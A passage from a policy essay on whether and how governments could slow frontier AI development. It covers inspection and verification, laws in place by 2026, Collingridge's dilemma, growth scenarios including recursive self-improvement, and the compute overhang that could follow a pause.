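The MIRI draft's rules would be intrusive, mainly for researchers, who would face interviews about their work and limits on what they could study. Inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets. The draft notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. But fewer people work in nuclear research than in machine learning, and machine learning is used in far more fields, so it would be harder to keep the rules narrow.

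Enforcing an agreement between countries could also cause a war. A government might attack a rival's data centres because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that the rival was secretly building superintelligence. Clear evidence from inspections would make such errors less likely. A milder agreement that countries mostly kept could be safer than a strict one that they enforced with military action.

### Preparing before deciding

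Much of the work on verification would be useful whichever of these designs a government chose, or if it chose none. Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures like this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They want policies that target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, and that have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless. The policies should also leave the spread of existing AI alone, avoid punishing careful companies and countries, and create no agency that others could easily misuse.

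Fist and colleagues recommend giving the government more information about automated research, developing ways to verify agreements, and keeping diplomatic options open. They also want to extend the American lead over China, which would give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations, though China might see this as a reason not to negotiate. They worry that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Preparation also carries a risk, since a working verification system makes a halt easier to impose for bad reasons as well as good ones. But without preparation, leaders who became convinced of the danger would have to wait a year or two for the tools, or rely on promises.

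### What governments had adopted by December 2026

No major government had adopted a halt, a cap on training compute or a mandatory waiting period by December 2026. A few had adopted weaker versions of the parts:

- **Compute thresholds.** In the European Union, developers must notify regulators when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, and must then test it and report serious incidents. They may still train it.
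- **Reporting.** California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise the alarm.
- **Testing.** In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
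- **Chip controls.** The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, with the aim of keeping its lead.

The United States has also shown that it can quickly stop the use of a model. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Zvi describes in *AI #173*. Officials said that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The shutdown was still in force a week later. It applied to finished models and not to training, so it was almost the reverse of the halt that safety advocates want. But it is evidence that the American government can interrupt a leading AI company.

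The strongest bill before Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass. The day before the bill's launch, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

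In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

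## What the position on the curve implies for slowing AI

A presidential veto, distrust between Washington and Beijing, or cheating by a rival could defeat a slowdown. None of these obstacles depends on where AI is on its S-curve, so being early on the curve does not by itself show that AI cannot be stopped.

### The missing premise

AI has become more capable because companies bought more chips every year, hired researchers and started larger training runs. Extending the growth curve shows what to expect if they carry on, but not what would happen if they chose differently. Concluding that nobody can stop AI also requires assuming that nobody can or will choose differently.

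SARS grew exponentially in early 2003. Health authorities isolated patients and traced their contacts, and the outbreak ended that July with about 8,100 known cases. Stopping AI is politically much harder than stopping an epidemic, because AI has investors and customers who want it to continue. That difference in incentives could exist even if the two growth curves looked identical.

People who doubt that a slowdown will happen usually give reasons like those in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026), a newsletter in favour of faster technological progress. Its writer, James Pethokoukis, lists five: the record of social media regulation, AI's potential benefits, political polarization, the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort, and competition with China. These reasons are serious, but they would be just as strong if AI were halfway up its curve. They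 can also change, and the same newsletter links to an article in which Pethokoukis argues that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown after all.

Some of the people developing AI expect to slow its progress. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who thought in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

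The best defence of the inference is that an early position means most of the benefits are still to come, so people will be very reluctant to give them up. But an early position also makes restraint more effective. Take a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, a k of 1 per year and an inflection point in year 5. If people halve k at the end of year 1, the quantity reaches 50 in year 9 instead of year 5, a delay of four years. If they wait until the end of year 4, the same restriction delays it by only one year.

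### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known theory about when to control a technology, now called Collingridge's dilemma, also favours acting early. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Among other things, he blamed competition, long lead times and scale. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the early ignorance is hard to avoid because many effects appear only once people have built products, sold them widely and come to rely on them.

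The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* recalls early predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and filter bubbles, and says things turned out to be much more complicated. A government that had regulated the early internet to prevent these effects could have done harm for little benefit. Today's forecasts of AI catastrophe could be wrong in the same way.

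Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can reverse. By this standard, limiting frontier training is better than publishing a model's weights, because a government can lift the limit but nobody can recall the weights. The biologists at Asilomar followed much the same principle and loosened their rules as evidence accumulated. But delay isn't fully reversible, since people who die waiting for a cure won't benefit when development resumes.

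### What is entrenched and what is concentrated

AI is already entrenched in some respects, most obviously investment. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who explains that companies recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world. These are strong reasons for one company not to slow down alone, but weaker ones against a joint slowdown, which would let each company sell its models for longer.

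Businesses also depend on AI more each year. Harvard's Ash Center argues that manufacturers and investors try to make a new technology indispensable by building it into existing systems, often prematurely, and that this becomes harder to undo the further it goes. However, this entrenches the use of existing models, which a halt to frontier development would not stop.

Published models are also entrenched, but they lag behind frontier models. *America First* calls it very plausible that slowing American frontier models would also slow open models elsewhere, though this judgment relies on one researcher's rough estimate of where open models' progress comes from.

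A few companies and their chip suppliers still control most of the means of making better models, though new supply chains and better methods will gradually change this. In Collingridge's terms, AI is therefore still at a fairly early stage. Frontier development can still be controlled, but doing so will probably get harder.

How much a slowdown is worth depends on what would happen without one: an early plateau, steady growth or an acceleration.

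### If progress soon levels off by itself

If AI is about to reach a plateau, a slowdown would gain little time. If only one year of progress remained, halving the pace would stretch it to two. That could still matter if models were going to gain a dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, just before leveling off, because defenders would have an extra year to prepare. The slowdown would also sacrifice few benefits. Companies would find it relatively easy to maintain, since a rival that sped ahead would soon reach the same ceiling.

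Investors would probably lose more from the plateau than from the slowdown. Li (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve, notes that many general-purpose technologies led to significant overinvestment, including the canals and railways of the 19th century. If AI companies have also built too much, slowing down sooner would reduce the losses.

People who expect a plateau have little reason to oppose a limit that takes effect only if they are wrong. A limit on how much models may improve each year would hardly constrain anyone if improvement had almost stopped, although it would still need inspectors, who could misuse their powers. A tight cap on compute could do more harm, because it might prevent researchers from finding the method that would end the plateau.

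In this case, governments would have plenty of time to prepare. But they can't count on having it, because forecasters usually recognise a plateau only after it has begun.

### If progress stays steady for years

If time horizons instead keep doubling every four months, models would go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month in about 14 months, and to those that take a working year in about 28. At half the pace, reaching these points would take 27 and 56 months. Halving the pace would therefore add about a year before models could do month-long tasks and more than two years before they could do year-long ones.

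Amodei says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he has four priorities: better day-to-day operation of monitoring and training systems, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside models) and testing. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used its recent delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that a company can use a delay well, though the figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the issues were.

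The slowdown would have to last through several elections and many product launches. It would start with public support, since *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Measurement would be a harder problem. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

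Cold War negotiators dealt with a similar problem by limiting only what they could check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. An AI treaty could likewise limit large training runs and leave most research alone, but this would slow progress less. If the tools to verify such a treaty take one to two years to develop, they could be ready before models can do a year's work, provided that development starts soon.

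### Whether a slower frontier could speed up useful progress

The main drawback of slowing steady progress would be delaying AI's benefits. The writer Venkatesh Rao disputes that this drawback is large. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), he sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." On his view, even accelerationists, who want technology to advance as quickly as possible, should want frontier AI to advance more slowly.

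Other writers offer reasons that would support Amodei. The LessWrong post *Basic argument* claims that an economy can adapt to new technology only so fast, and that AI growth beyond this limit adds risks without benefits. The technology analyst Ben Thompson strongly opposes the philosophy behind Amodei's proposal, but in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) he accepts that rapid improvement has opened several gaps, including one he calls the capability overhang, and that slower improvement would narrow them. He sees this partly as a business advantage for the leading companies.

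Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds a political reason for slowing AI. The worst outcome for a technology optimist is a crackdown close to nationalisation, with the state deciding who may build and use AI. He thinks this is most likely if AI advances fast enough to frighten politicians, so moderate pacing now could prevent a much longer interruption later.

The adoption figures partly support Rao. Most American firms don't use AI, and most users were slow to try reasoning models, so there would be a great deal of useful work left to do even if frontier progress slowed. Firms might also adopt AI sooner if they didn't expect a better model within months.

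Faster improvement still brings some benefit, even when adoption is slow. A firm that takes three years to adopt AI can start with the newest model, so it gains from the improvements made while it waited. Some uses also need better models than exist today. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines to argue that a technology often does little for an industry until it becomes useful enough, then raises productivity there very quickly. In an industry where AI hasn't yet reached that threshold, slowing improvement in the best models postpones the gain.

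Rao's slogan is therefore plausible for uses that existing models can already handle, and doubtful for the rest. The frontier has never slowed for long enough to test it. Disagreement about pace may also be smaller than it seems. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi argues that opponents of pacing want progress that is extremely fast by historical standards but not especially fast compared with what self-improving AI might bring.

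### If AI research feeds on itself

A slowdown would be most valuable and hardest to maintain in a runaway. Fist and Khan can't rule out weekly or even daily advances as large as Claude Mythos's jump in cybersecurity skills. Leicht asks what regulators could learn from quarterly reports if models changed that fast.

Modest measures would gain very little time. Lifland's group estimates that if companies adopted Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway would still need six more generations of Claude.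 Six 14-day waits would then add up to only 12 weeks.

Longer waits or strict limits on automated research could gain more, but each month of delay would postpone more progress than it would today, and competitors would have a stronger reason to cheat. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the result depends partly on how much the winner gains and how much harm a loss of control would do. Recursive self-improvement raises both. In one version, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it until it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Having fewer chips does not stop it. If the model is right, persuading Beijing of the danger would do more to protect an American slowdown than tighter export controls would.

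Very little time may be left to prepare. Rodriguez reports that one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. Verification tools might not be ready by then. The domestic measures that Lifland and colleagues propose could start much sooner, so they would probably have to come first.

### Smith's objection

Smith thinks the debate about pacing matters much less than people assume. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he argues, halving the pace would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would require a complete halt. He thinks governments could slow AI if they were frightened enough, but not halt it. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the competitive advantage of automation is so great that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. Smith also expects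 AI to become superhuman in most fields fairly soon even without an explosion.

His arithmetic is roughly right, because halving the pace doubles the time left before any given level of capability. So a slowdown gains the least time when the danger is closest. But gaining two to five years would be more valuable than he allows, because two extra years could be enough to finish the verification tools that a longer slowdown would need.

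Smith also says alignment research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began, though he accepts that pacing might help it keep up with steady progress. That makes the years before an explosion more valuable, since safety researchers would have to finish most of their work before it began.

Smith considers only slowing all progress or halting it, not limiting the feedback itself, for example with a waiting period. Leicht describes an enforced speed limit as a practical way to ban the strongest form of recursive self-improvement. But the limit would have to last until alignment was solved, and a company or country that secretly broke it could still start runaway self-improvement. Smith is right that slowing down isn't a permanent solution, but it can still be important.

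Häggström also thinks slowing down isn't enough, but he concludes that developers must stop. He and Vinge disagree mainly about whether a halt is possible. Vinge's claim about competitive advantage restates the race argument and has the same weaknesses.

### Overhang after a pause

A pause could make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training frontier models but keep buying chips and improving methods, they build up an overhang of chips and ideas, all of which they can use in their first training run after the pause. They can't, however, save the computing time that goes unused during the pause.

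If compute kept growing 5-fold a year and methods kept improving 3-fold during a one-year pause, the first run afterward could have up to 15 times as much effective compute as the last run before it. That is a normal year's progress in a single step, or about 14 points on the ECI and an eightfold increase in the time horizon. AI would be no further ahead than without the pause, but people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models.

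The jump is smaller if the pause also slows chip purchases or research:

| During a one-year pause | Effective compute of the next run | Normal progress in one jump |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5x, methods improve 3x | 15x | 12 months |
| Compute grows 5x, methods stand still | 5x | 7 months |
| Compute stands still, methods improve 3x | 3x | 5 months |
| Compute grows 1.4x, methods improve 1.26x | 1.8x | 2.5 months |

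The bottom row is plausible for a long pause, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for frontier training, and researchers couldn't test new methods at full scale. At those rates, even a five-year pause would produce only about a 17-fold overhang. But companies might keep buying chips to serve customers, and in a short pause they would already have placed most of their orders.

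Historical evidence gives little support to fears of a large jump. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for a similar effect in other technologies and concluded that it is uncommon. Land speed records showed some rapid catching up, but it didn't last. The US navy grew somewhat similarly between the world wars, though for different reasons, and the other great powers' navies did not. These cases are only a rough guide to AI, because few technologies have had an input that improved as quickly as AI chips and methods.

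Lifland's group estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but the company would still make up for more than 90% of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and no frontier pause has been long enough to test it.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the related objection that faster progress now might make later progress smoother. Overhang is a better argument against a pause that ends abruptly than against slowing down in general. A waiting period lets training continue, so chips and methods don't build up unused in the same way. Requiring companies to use all their chips to serve customers during a pause doesn't avoid the problem, since they could switch those chips back to training the day it ended.

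Governments could avoid most of the jump by lifting a pause in stages. If each new run could use at most twice the effective compute of the largest previous run, a company would need four runs to use up a 15-fold overhang, and testers could examine each model before the next run began. Regulators can measure physical compute much more easily than improvements in methods, so they would have to limit increases in physical compute to less than twofold to account for better methods, or check each model's capabilities directly.
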